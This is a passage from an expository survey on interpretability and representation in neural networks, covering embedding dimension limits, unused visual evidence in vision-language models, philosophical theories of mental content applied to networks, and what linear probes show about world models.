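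They also put the problem into plain language in a dataset called LIMIT. It has documents such as "Jon likes apples" and queries such as "Who likes apples?", and together the queries cover every combination of relevant documents in a small set. Leading embedding models did badly on it, though a person would find the questions trivial.

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (May 2026), Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues replied that dimension is much less of an obstacle than this suggests. They start from an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents if any positive margin is acceptable. A polynomial shows how this can work for k = 2. The documents are numbered, and document t gets the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). If documents a and b are relevant, the query is the vector of coefficients of ½ − (t − a)²(t − b)². The dot product is then the value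 of the polynomial at t, which is ½ for a and b and at most −½ for every other document.

Scaling these vectors to length one nearly eliminates the gap. With five dimensions and 1,000 documents, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a gap of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is far below the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so although the result is correct, no working search engine could rely on it.

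A margin of m requires relevant documents to score at least τ + m and irrelevant ones at most τ − m, where τ is a threshold. The gap between them is 2m, so the bound of Weller and colleagues applies unchanged. Bangachev and colleagues prove that this bound isn't tight. If every group of k documents out of n must be retrievable, the margin can't exceed about 1/(2√k) in any number of dimensions, and reaching a margin of that order takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). For a fixed k, the required dimension therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of documents.

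So geometry alone can't explain why models with hundreds or thousands of dimensions fail on pairs of documents in LIMIT. The cubic curve also seems specific to one training procedure. With a different loss function, Bangachev and colleagues found working vectors in far fewer dimensions than with the one Weller and colleagues used.

Dimension may still be a limit for queries with very many relevant documents. For k = 1,000 relevant documents out of n = ten million, Weller and colleagues calculate a minimum of 4,257 dimensions at a margin of 0.1. That margin is impossible, since it can't exceed 1/(2√1,000), or about 0.016. At possible margins, the estimate is k log(n/k), or about 9,200, times a constant that the theory doesn't determine. But real users ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible groups of 1,000 documents, and a system that serves only those may need fewer dimensions.

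### Errors despite the evidence

The injectivity theorem covers prompts made of tokens, and Nikolaou and colleagues call its extension to vision an open problem. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. An image encoder computes activations for each patch of the picture, an adapter converts these into the format of text embeddings, and a language model writes the answer. If such a model calls a red traffic light green, its activations may have lacked information about the colour, which a better image encoder would fix. The activations may instead have contained that information without it influencing the answer, in which case a better image encoder would not fix the error.

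In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each of these happens. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, about the colour, material or shape of objects in roughly 6,000 photographs. In these models the picture comes before the question, so the activations at the picture's positions can't contain information from the question.

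The VELens probe uses the part of the language model that normally turns a final state into scores for the next word. It applies this part to each patch of the picture to rank the whole vocabulary. For a yellow car, VELens measures what share of the other colour words rank below "yellow" in the patches showing the car. This gives one score per layer, and a small classifier trained on the dataset's labels uses all the scores to predict whether the patches contain evidence for yellow. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best combination of probes reached 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

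The probes found evidence for both the object and the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues classify these errors as failures of use.

Since a probe can be wrong, they also derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present. It was absent in the remaining 1 − μ, and the probe reports "nothing found" for some fraction q of those. For LLaVA the probe reported this in 15.6% of all errors, so (1 − μ)q can't be more than 15.6%. Nobody can measure q directly. Veikherman and colleagues therefore added noise to the object in each picture, measured how often the probe then reported "nothing found", and assumed that q is at least as high. This gives

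μ ≥ 1 − P(nothing found | error) / P(nothing found after noise | error).

The lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's figure implies that the probe found nothing in about 69% of the noisy pictures, since 0.156/0.69 is about 0.225, which is 1 − 0.775. For the upper bound, blurring everything around the object to make it stand out raised LLaVA's detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8%, so this bound is not very informative.

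The assumption about q is the weak point. It would fail if the probe could predict "wood" from the presence of a table alone, because noise that hides the table also removes that clue. The probe would then return "nothing found" more often for noisy pictures than for clear pictures whose material the model did not encode, and the true share of failures of use could be below the bound.

An intervention gives some independent support. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention that the text positions paid to the object's patches, which requires knowing where the object is. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, a difference in the predicted direction. But some of that 12% may be cases where the probes missed evidence that was present. About three quarters of the errors with evidence also stayed wrong, so too little attention to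 the right patches is at most part of the problem.

### The hand-off from vision to language

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, by Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), identifies one point where information fails to pass through a model. They tested three models on 768 simple scatter plots, each with 1 to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions. The best model answered 69.3% of the questions correctly. All three always counted the points correctly when there was one and incorrectly when there were 16.

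Linear probes on the image encoders read the coordinates of every shape with 100% accuracy, on combinations of coordinates that Tartaglini and colleagues left out of the probes' training. The probes did worse in the language models' layers. For LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply as soon as the picture entered the language model and never recovered. For LLaMA-3.2, it rose from layer to layer but didn't reach the encoder's level. For InternVL3, the most accurate of the three models, it stayed fairly high.

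Tartaglini and colleagues then gave the models the correct coordinates as text. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially, which suggests they could do much of the arithmetic but had lacked usable numbers. InternVL3, which already listed coordinates almost perfectly, changed little. None of the models answered everything correctly, even with the correct coordinates.

Coordinates do not always help either. When the models had to judge a correlation or find an outlier on plots with up to 128 points, a correct list of coordinates made their answers worse. Fine-tuning (further training on a specific kind of task) raised InternVL3's score from 67.1% to 85.9% and the other two models' scores to about 78%, but no model came close to a perfect score.

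### What fine-tuning does to an image encoder

Developers often take an image encoder that already works well and train it further together with a language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examines how this changed SigLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-OneVision. The study applied simple readers to activations from the original SigLIP, from the fine-tuned encoder after the adapter, and from the picture's positions inside the language model. For the language model, it reports the best result from any layer.

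| Task | Original SigLIP | Fine-tuned encoder | Best in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate an object from its background | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Find the shared object in several pictures | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Mark the region that matches a class name | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Mark the object that a phrase describes | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Match points between two pictures | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
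| Follow an object through a video | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

The scores use different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The original encoder did better than the fine-tuned one on all six tasks. Liu and colleagues describe this as a loss of visual information, but the tasks measure only what a simple reader can extract. The fine-tuned encoder may still contain some of the information that such a reader can no longer extract from it. The adapter may also account for part of the drop.

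Every score goes up in the last column, even though the language model receives only the fine-tuned encoder's output and, by the data processing inequality, can't add information about the picture. The scores rise because the model's layers rearrange the information so that it is easier to read. These are the best results, however, and most positions in the network did worse. On tasks that involve marking regions, performance rose until about layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply, probably because the later layers are preparing the text of the answer.

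Some of the information in the language model never reaches its output. For 33.3% of the questions about artistic style in BLINK, a test of visual perception, Liu and colleagues found that the language model contained the correct information but gave a wrong final answer.

### Blurring the evidence

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models use the part of a picture that a question is about. Zhang blurred that part and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, they barely changed for 40% to 97% of the samples.

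Zhang then took 83 samples to which at least one model's output had hardly responded. Linear probes on each model's own image encoder could tell the blurred pictures from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the most likely answer token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of at least 65 percentage points for every model. This overstates the difference between what the encoders detect and what the answers reflect, since random guessing already scores 50%. Detecting a blur is also easier than reading the colour or shape that the question is about, and Zhang chose the samples because of that weak response.

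An insensitive answer can still be correct, because the rest of the scene may be enough to infer the answer. For Qwen3-VL on POPE, a benchmark about which objects a picture contains, the least sensitive fifth of samples had an error rate of 10.5%, while the most sensitive fifth had no errors. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, the least sensitive samples had a lower error rate (15%) than the most sensitive (25%).

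### Where models fail and why they fail

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models, including some of the strongest available. The five best gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all four versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers.

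Kelly and colleagues sorted the errors by the kind of task, without looking inside the models, so their finding that most failures are failures of visual perception doesn't show that the encoders miss what is in the picture. They would class a miscount of mugs as an error of visual perception whether or not the encoder's activations contained every mug. Veikherman and colleagues looked only at errors about pictures and asked what caused them. If their 70% figure for Qwen also held for the exam, then of every 100 wrong answers, 73 would involve visual perception, of which 51 would be failures of use and 22 failures of encoding.

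Nobody has shown that the 70% holds here. It comes from a much smaller model and from questions about colour, material and shape, while the exam also includes counting and reading. The 73% depends on which questions Kelly and colleagues included. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

They also found that extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. Either cause could explain this. Reasoning in words can't recover information about a mug if the encoder left it out. If the encoder did record the information, reasoning may still not help when the language model can't read it from the activations, as happened with the points in the scatter plots.

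## What makes an internal state stand for something in the world

The claim that a state *stands for* a property is stronger than the claim that a probe can read the property from it or that the network uses it, because a state that stands for something can also misrepresent it. Suppose one unit in an image network becomes strongly active whenever the input image contains a dog. There is an immediate problem with the answer most people would give, that the unit stands for dogs because dogs activate it.

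Philosophers use the word *content* for what a state stands for. They have tried for decades to explain what gives a state its content, mostly for states of the brain, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, none of their proposals has won general agreement.

### The horse in poor light

If a photograph of a horse at dusk also activates the dog unit, the network seems to have mistaken a horse for a dog. The simple causal theory can't count this as a mistake, because it holds that a state stands for whatever makes it active. The unit's content is then "dog or horse at dusk", and the response is correct. The same reasoning makes every other apparent error a correct response. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* because the theory produces contents joined by "or". Landau and Keren (2026) use the dog and horse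 example in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to argue that machine learning researchers face the problem too.

An internal state can have causes it doesn't stand for, even when no mistake is involved. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make a person think of dogs when there is no dog nearby, but the thought doesn't mean "dog or question about Fido". In a network, researchers can set a unit's activation to any value they like, so the activation's possible causes include a researcher's intervention.

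When a unit responds to a picture of a dog, every step between the dog and the unit helps cause the response, so why does the unit stand for the dog and not for the pixel pattern? Choosing the cause most closely tied to the response would not single out the dog. The activations *h* depend on the dog *s* only through the pixels *x*, so by the data processing inequality I(h; s) ≤ I(h; x), which means the activations always carry at least as much information about the pixels as about the dog.

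### Causes and information

Causes must still play some part in determining what a representation stands for. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper started much of the modern debate, considered a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Resemblance alone can't explain this, since the photograph looks equally like both sisters. Causal accounts also need no interpreter. A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them.

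Fred Dretske built a theory on information of this kind in 1981. A state *indicates* a condition if, given a suitable background, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door only if nothing else, such as a squirrel, presses it. Indication alone can't be content, because content can be wrong, and a state that indicates a dog never occurs without one. Baker and colleagues make a similar point with a person whose prism glasses flip the image reaching their eyes. The person reaches left for an object on the right, yet their visual states carry as much information about its position as anyone else's.

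One repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. This rules out the horse at dusk but still counts the pixels, which are part of the causal chain from dog to unit in any light. Fodor also asked why a state that means "dog" in good light should still mean "dog" in bad light, rather than "dog or horse".

Fodor's own theory looks at how the causal links depend on one another. If dogs stopped activating the state, horses at dusk would stop activating it too, but dogs would still activate it if horses no longer did. On this theory, the state means "dog" because the other links depend on the link to dogs. This explains the horse case better than the case of the researcher at the keyboard, whose ability to activate the state doesn't depend on dogs. Pixel patterns are also a problem. If dogs changed their appearance, the old doglike patterns would still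 activate the state, so the link to dogs seems to depend on the link to pixels. Critics also suspect that the horse link depends on the dog link only because the state already means "dog", which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

### What a state is for

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a pressure gauge. The causal facts are the same in both uses, so what the tube measures depends on what it is for. This is the best argument for explaining content by *function*. A thing can also have a function that it fails to perform. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and a state whose function is to register dogs is in error when a horse activates it.

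On the usual account, the function of a body part is what natural selection favoured it for, so a function doesn't require a designer. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping sounds, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan emphasised the *consumers* of a state, the systems that use it to do their own jobs. Suppose a brain state makes a rabbit freeze when a dog is near. The systems that control freezing have helped rabbits survive because the state matched the presence of dogs. On Millikan's account, the state therefore represents the dog rather than the pattern on the rabbit's retina, since only the dog is a danger to the rabbit.

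According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to these accounts is that functions are too indeterminate to fix a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. In that case the magnets have misrepresented the water if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both functions, because the bacteria find the low-oxygen mud by following the field.

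Dretske answered that a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it could also learn to use light to find low oxygen, and later some other signal, there would be no fixed list of nearby signals for its state to stand for. Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies. For a network whose parameters stay fixed after training, the list is complete when training ends.

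Nicholas Shea, in a 2018 book, allowed functions to come from learning as well as from evolution. On his account, a behaviour's function depends on what *stabilised* it, meaning the reason it persisted. The frog's habit of snapping at small dark things persisted because most of them were flies, or at least nutritious, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed. This rules out "dark spot" as the content of the frog's internal state, but leaves both "fly" and "nutritious object" as candidates.

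Training a network is a stabilising process of this kind. Suppose the training pictures include horses at dusk, labelled "horse". Whenever the dog unit pushes the answer towards "dog" for one of these pictures, the loss rises and the update weakens that response. The unit's response to dogs survived training because it helped the network classify dogs, whereas its response to horses survived despite the corrections, so a later response to a horse is an error. If the labellers had called all such horses "dog", the unit would, by the same reasoning, stand for "dog or horse at dusk". Label errors like those that Luccioni and Rolnick found in ImageNet can therefore affect what a network's states stand for as well as its accuracy.

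It is hard to determine what a unit stands for when its training set has no horses at dusk. Fodor argued that a learner who mistakes a fox for a dog the day after training would have made the same mistake if shown a fox during training, so the training supports "dog or fox" as well as "dog". Appealing to what the teacher meant can't explain how content arises in the first place, because it assumes that the teacher's thoughts already have content. A user who only wants to know how to read a network's output can rely on what the teacher meant, but then the unit stands for dogs partly because people interpret it that way.

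### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, which he called Swampman, would walk, talk and call dogs "dogs". But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's theory none of its brain states has a function and none is about dogs. Many people find that hard to believe of something that behaves exactly like a person.

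A causal theorist can hold that Swampman's states have content even though he has no history. Artiga (2012) explains that Jesse Prinz ties a state's content to what would cause it in nearby possible situations, regardless of what caused it in the past. Dogs would activate Swampman's dog state, so it can represent dogs. But horses at dusk would also activate it, so the theory needs a further condition to exclude them.

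Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. Once Swampman starts to act, gets feedback and keeps the habits that work, those states can acquire content. Landau and Keren conclude from this that the lack of an evolutionary past need not rule out content in language models, which do have a history of training.

There could also be a swamp network, if someone filled in a network's parameters at random and happened to hit the exact values of a trained one. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. On Shea's account, only the trained network's states have content, at least at first, so inspecting a finished network cannot establish what its states stand for without some knowledge of how they arose. Critics can object that a difference nobody could detect in the network has no scientific use. A defender would answer that the difference helps explain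 why the networks succeed, since the trained network does so because of its past encounters with data and the swamp network does so by chance.

Researchers can recover some of this history. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to follow features in two small language models through training. They then removed groups of features and measured how much the prediction loss rose, in nats (units like bits, but with natural logarithms). In the smaller model, removing 51 features that had persisted through most of training raised the loss by 0.90 nats. Removing 49 features with a similar place in the finished network but a less stable past raised it by 0.57 nats, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. In the larger model, the difference was clear: the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats. A feature's past is therefore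 a useful clue to its present role. But this doesn't show that the past determines what a feature represents, since a duplicate of the finished model that arose by chance would show the same increases in loss.

### Newman's objection

Accounts based on *structural correspondence* use maps as their model of representation. A rat's brain contains place cells, each of which is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections with each other, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the places. According to several models of route planning, the rat may use this pattern to work out a short path to a goal before it moves. The best argument for these accounts is that they explain how a creature can reason about places it isn't sensing by using relations among its own states that match relations among the places.

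A match in structure between internal states and objects in the world is very easy to get, a problem the mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. For example, any four objects can be paired with four network states that have different activation levels, and the objects can then be ranked in the same order as their paired states.

| State | Activation | Object |
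|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | spoon |
| B | 0.6 | cloud |
| C | 0.4 | violin |
| D | 0.1 | brick |

Among the four states, "more active than" holds for six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. If we match A with the spoon, B with the cloud, C with the violin and D with the brick, we can define a relation R that holds only for the corresponding pairs of objects: spoon–cloud, spoon–violin, spoon–brick, cloud–violin, cloud–brick and violin–brick. R then holds between two objects exactly when "more active than" holds between their states, so the correspondence is perfect. The objects can be matched with the states in 24 ways, and each has its own R. The same method works for any pattern among the states, not just an ordering. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations, which include a copy of every pattern the states could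 show. Saying that *some* relation on the objects has the right structure therefore means only that there are at least four objects.

One could allow only relations that people recognise, such as "heavier than". That excludes the spoon and the cloud, but four dogs might fall into the same order by weight, age and price, and the order alone would not tell us which of these the internal states stand for.

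The usual solution is to require that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Drawing on Shea, Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this into two conditions. First, later processing must respond to the relation among the states. Slight colour differences among a person's neurons might happen to mirror something outside, but this would be irrelevant because nothing in the brain reacts to those differences. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the states match the thing they correspond to. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances between asteroids, but asteroids make no difference to whether the frog eats.

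Suppose the network uses its four activations to choose a lead strong enough for each of the four dogs. A lead may snap if the activations stop matching the dogs' weights, but it doesn't matter if they stop matching the dogs' ages or prices. The network therefore uses the correspondence with weight, and not those with age, price or Newman's arbitrary lists.

The repair relies on a standard of success, and a structural account needs a source for that standard. Williams takes it from training history, as Shea does, so the swamp network and the magnetic bacteria are problems for this account too.

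### Can text reach the world?

A language model trained only on text has had no sensory contact with the things it describes, such as dogs. Bender and Koller (2020) compared such a model to a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and eventually answers in place of one of them. The octopus may produce a sensible reply about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one. Words do give the model an indirect causal link to things in the world, but Williams notes that this link is weak because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional.

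Structural correspondence looks more promising. Williams cites work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that three language models arranged colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours, with similar colours close together. The match was modest but statistically significant. However, the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in text also mirrors the relations between the colours. The models may use only their match with the text, in which case their match with the colours would be a side effect.

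Some experiments show that models use relations between their states. Merullo and colleagues extracted the change that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model. Adding that change when the model was about to answer "China" could make it answer "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Even when it works, it doesn't show whether the model is using facts about capitals or facts about words.

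Whether a model represents the world or only what people write about it depends on what counts as success for the model. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Initial training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so by Shea's standard its task is to predict text. Later training often uses human ratings of whether answers are helpful and honest. The meaning and truth of an answer then help to explain why the model keeps giving it, so describing the world correctly becomes part of its task.

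A model that has had only its initial training might still exploit facts about the world. To continue a text by somebody who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then adjust them. Williams therefore proposes an experiment in which researchers change a model's activations to more closely match either the real capitals or the associations in text, which may pair Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. Whichever change improves performance more would show which match the model exploits.

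Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They shifted two models' activations for a city away from the values that fitted its true coordinates, and the models got much worse at naming its country. Shifting the activations towards those values helped only a little. But they didn't test whether the activations matched text statistics instead, and they scored answers by whether they were true, although neither model had been trained on human ratings.

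A sceptic's best reply to Williams is to return to the example of the horse at dusk. Raters reward answers that seem right to them. If they believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will stabilise the answer "Sydney", so perhaps the task is only to convince raters. Shea's treatment of the frog suggests an answer, since raters approve of many answers *because* they are true, just as snapping at dark spots fed the frog because the spots were flies. This is persuasive where raters check facts, but much less so where they go by impression. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly worries instead that compressing text preserves its statistical structure but loses the ties between a statement and the particular evidence for it. This is a stronger reason to distrust a model's statements than to deny that its states have content.

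### Would success be a miracle?

Many philosophers of science hold that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least approximately true. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this *no-miracles argument* to neural networks. They adopt three criteria from Harding for when activations represent a property. A probe must be able to read the property from the activations, removing that information must harm performance, and transplanting it into another input's activations must make the network more likely to mistake that input for one with the property. They concede that meeting these criteria doesn't clearly connect the activations with the world. To make that connection, they argue that networks predict new cases so well that it would be a miracle if their internal states didn't at least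 roughly correspond to things in the world.

We can't infer from one network's success alone that its internal states are probably accurate, because that also depends on how common accurate networks are. Suppose 95% of networks with accurate internal states succeed, and 5% of the others do. If only one network in 100 is accurate, then 0.95% of all networks are both accurate and successful, and 4.95% are successful but inaccurate, so only 16% of the successful networks are accurate. We can use the success rate of a whole field to estimate how common accurate networks are. If 30% of networks succeed, the accurate share *a* must satisfy 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.30, so a is about 28%, and 88% of the successful networks are accurate.

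The conclusion then depends on the assumed 5%, which could be far too low. In the earlier example with three bits, the agreement between b and c let a rule score 95% by tracking b, without ever receiving c, so its success was no miracle. A defender's best answer is to look for success after such agreements break down. That rule fell to 55%, so if a network keeps predicting well when the obvious stand-ins fail, its success is much harder to explain away.

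Even this may not show what individual states stand for. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep networks often track real regularities and predict reliably while remaining "symbolically misaligned" with their targets. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) replaces an earlier argument by the same authors for representations with a weaker one for *quasi-representations*, which have every feature of representations except being about something. The weaker argument is easier to defend, and the paper applies it to the weather-forecasting system GraphCast, but it doesn't settle whether a state is about something, which was the question with the dog and the horse.

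### When models agree

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow, they arrange the same items in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is that this happens because all the models approximate a single underlying reality. The strength of the agreement depends on how researchers measure it. Landau and Keren argue that no such measurement could establish what the models represent.

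Suppose two image networks both respond to dogs and to horses at dusk, and agree on how similar any two pictures are. Both may represent dogs and mistake horses at dusk for them, or both may represent "dog or horse at dusk" and be correct. Their agreement is compatible with either interpretation. Networks can also agree because their inputs are encoded in the same way. Ordinary photographs don't record ultraviolet, so any two networks that receive them will agree in treating blue tits that differ only in the ultraviolet as the same.

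Landau and Keren accept a more modest reading, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. To work out from there what each state represents, they recommend finding out what it does in a particular task and which later parts of the network use it.

The best reply for Huh and colleagues builds on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's suggestion that models converge because they are approaching the true structure of the process that generates their data. The suggestion is most convincing when the models' inputs are encoded differently. An image network receives no tokens and a text model receives no pixels, so the two can have dogs in common but not tokens or pixels. This resembles Dretske's idea that several routes to the same thing help determine what a state is about. Bad light also can't make a text model confuse a dog with a horse, so comparing the two models might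 expose the image network's mistake.

But people wrote the text and chose what to photograph, so the common structure could come from how people sort animals, which usually follows real differences between the animals but doesn't have to. When the two models differ about the animal at dusk, we also can't tell which is wrong by comparing them, only by finding out what the animal was.

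## How to test whether a model has learned the structure of its domain

To test whether a model has captured the facts of its domain, researchers need to know those facts themselves. They often don't know all the facts about a photograph, so much of this work uses board games, simulated planets and computer-drawn scenes, where they can look up every fact. The linear probe is the weakest common test. The strongest tests change a network's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

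### What a probe's score means

Researchers score a linear probe on inputs that they did not use to train it. If the property z that it predicts is a number, the usual score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of z),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

The same score can mean very different things. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well some simple facts about the input already predict the property, and the ceiling is how well the whole input could predict it. The informative figure is how much of the gap the probe covers:

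(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, reported that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are, because probes could read a place's coordinates from the activations for its name. Spelling patterns differ between regions, so Garg predicted the coordinates from short letter sequences in the names alone and got an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. The published probes still closed 63% to 77% of the gap between such spelling-only scores and a perfect score, so spelling alone doesn't explain their success. Within New York City, however, spelling alone scored 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so their results there aren't evidence that the model has a map of the city.

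The ceiling matters when conditions change, because a probe's score can fall even if the representation has not got worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. When the studies became noisier, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The data had become less informative, but the networks still extracted about the same share of the available information.

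### Reading an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs that they enclose. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It never receives the rules or a picture of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that small nonlinear probes could classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a randomly initialised network. Linear probes failed at this, but Nanda and colleagues later found that they work if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

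The difference may arise because a disc's colour depends on whether two yes-or-no facts match, which no linear readout can compute from a separate number for each fact. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. If the activations record ownership and turn along separate directions, a linear probe for colour will do badly even though the activations contain the information needed to determine it.

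Garg's floor for Othello uses only who placed each disc and ignores all flips. For colour, this floor gets 80% of squares right and a linear probe gets 74%, so the probe's accuracy could come from disc placement alone. The linear probe for ownership gets 99%, far above its floor of 81%, so the activations must reflect the flips.

### A random network can pass too

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, October 2026) showed that a network can pass the probe test without having learned anything. In the paper's simulation, two latent variables between −1 and 1 describe the state of the domain. A two-layer network receives only 256 random cosine waves computed from these variables. Even when the network's parameters are random, a linear probe recovers both variables almost perfectly once the network is about 100 units wide.

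A probe can score high on an untrained network because each random unit computes a different nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function. Training the probe finds the weights. Since the network itself was not trained, the high score reflects how many different functions were available to the probe.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. A network is a *linear world model* of some latent variables if its activations have the form

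h = Wz̃ + μ + ε, with E‖ε‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖² for a small σ².

Here z̃ contains the latent variables, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. W is a matrix, μ is the average activation vector, and ε is everything else, which must be uncorrelated with z̃. ‖W‖², the sum of the squared entries of W, is the variance that the latent variables account for, and σ² limits how large the remaining variance can be relative to it. This definition requires the latent variables to account for most of the variation in the activations, whereas a probe only requires them to be present somewhere.

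Suppose a network has five uncorrelated activations with variances 20, 15, 10, 4 and 1. The last equals a bird's beak length in suitable units, and the others depend on the background and the light. A probe that copies the last activation predicts beak length with an R² of 1. But beak length accounts for only 1 of the total variance of 50, or 2%, so σ² would have to be 49.

*Reverse prediction* detects this by predicting the activations from the latent variables. Its score is

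R²(reverse) = ‖W‖² / (‖W‖² + E‖ε‖²),

which is 1/50 = 0.02 in the example. No single variable could score above 20/50 = 0.40, because the most variable direction has only that share of the variance. Beak length therefore reaches 5% of its ceiling.

*Spectral concentration* measures how much of the variation along the activations' leading directions can be predicted from the latent variables. The leading directions are those in which the activations vary most, and the test uses as many of them as there are latent variables. In the example, the leading direction is unrelated to beaks, so the score is 0. The remaining test, *transfer*, involves training a probe on pictures in one visual style and testing it on pictures in another style with the same latent variables.

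A low score on any of the three rules out a linear world model of the chosen variables, but high scores on all three don't prove that there is one.

In the simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues also trained the network to report the latent variables through a linear readout. With 1,024 units, its forward R² was 1.000 both with and without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it, while random networks levelled off near 0.2. Variance from other sources was therefore less than 1% of the variance from the latent variables with weight decay, and about 28% without it.

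Weight decay penalises large weights, and a readout needs a large weight to recover a variable from a small signal. For example, if an activation equals 0.1z, the readout needs a weight of 10 to recover z. Weight decay can therefore push training towards networks in which z has a bigger share of the variance.

### Pretrained vision models

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 scenes with four people and two animals, half in a style called AquaWorld and half in one called WestWorld. They probed the vision model DINOv3 for the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions. The average forward R² was 0.88. The same architecture with random parameters scored 0.33, or 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights. With 768 activations, the random network did not match the trained one, so the simulation result does not make every probe score uninformative.

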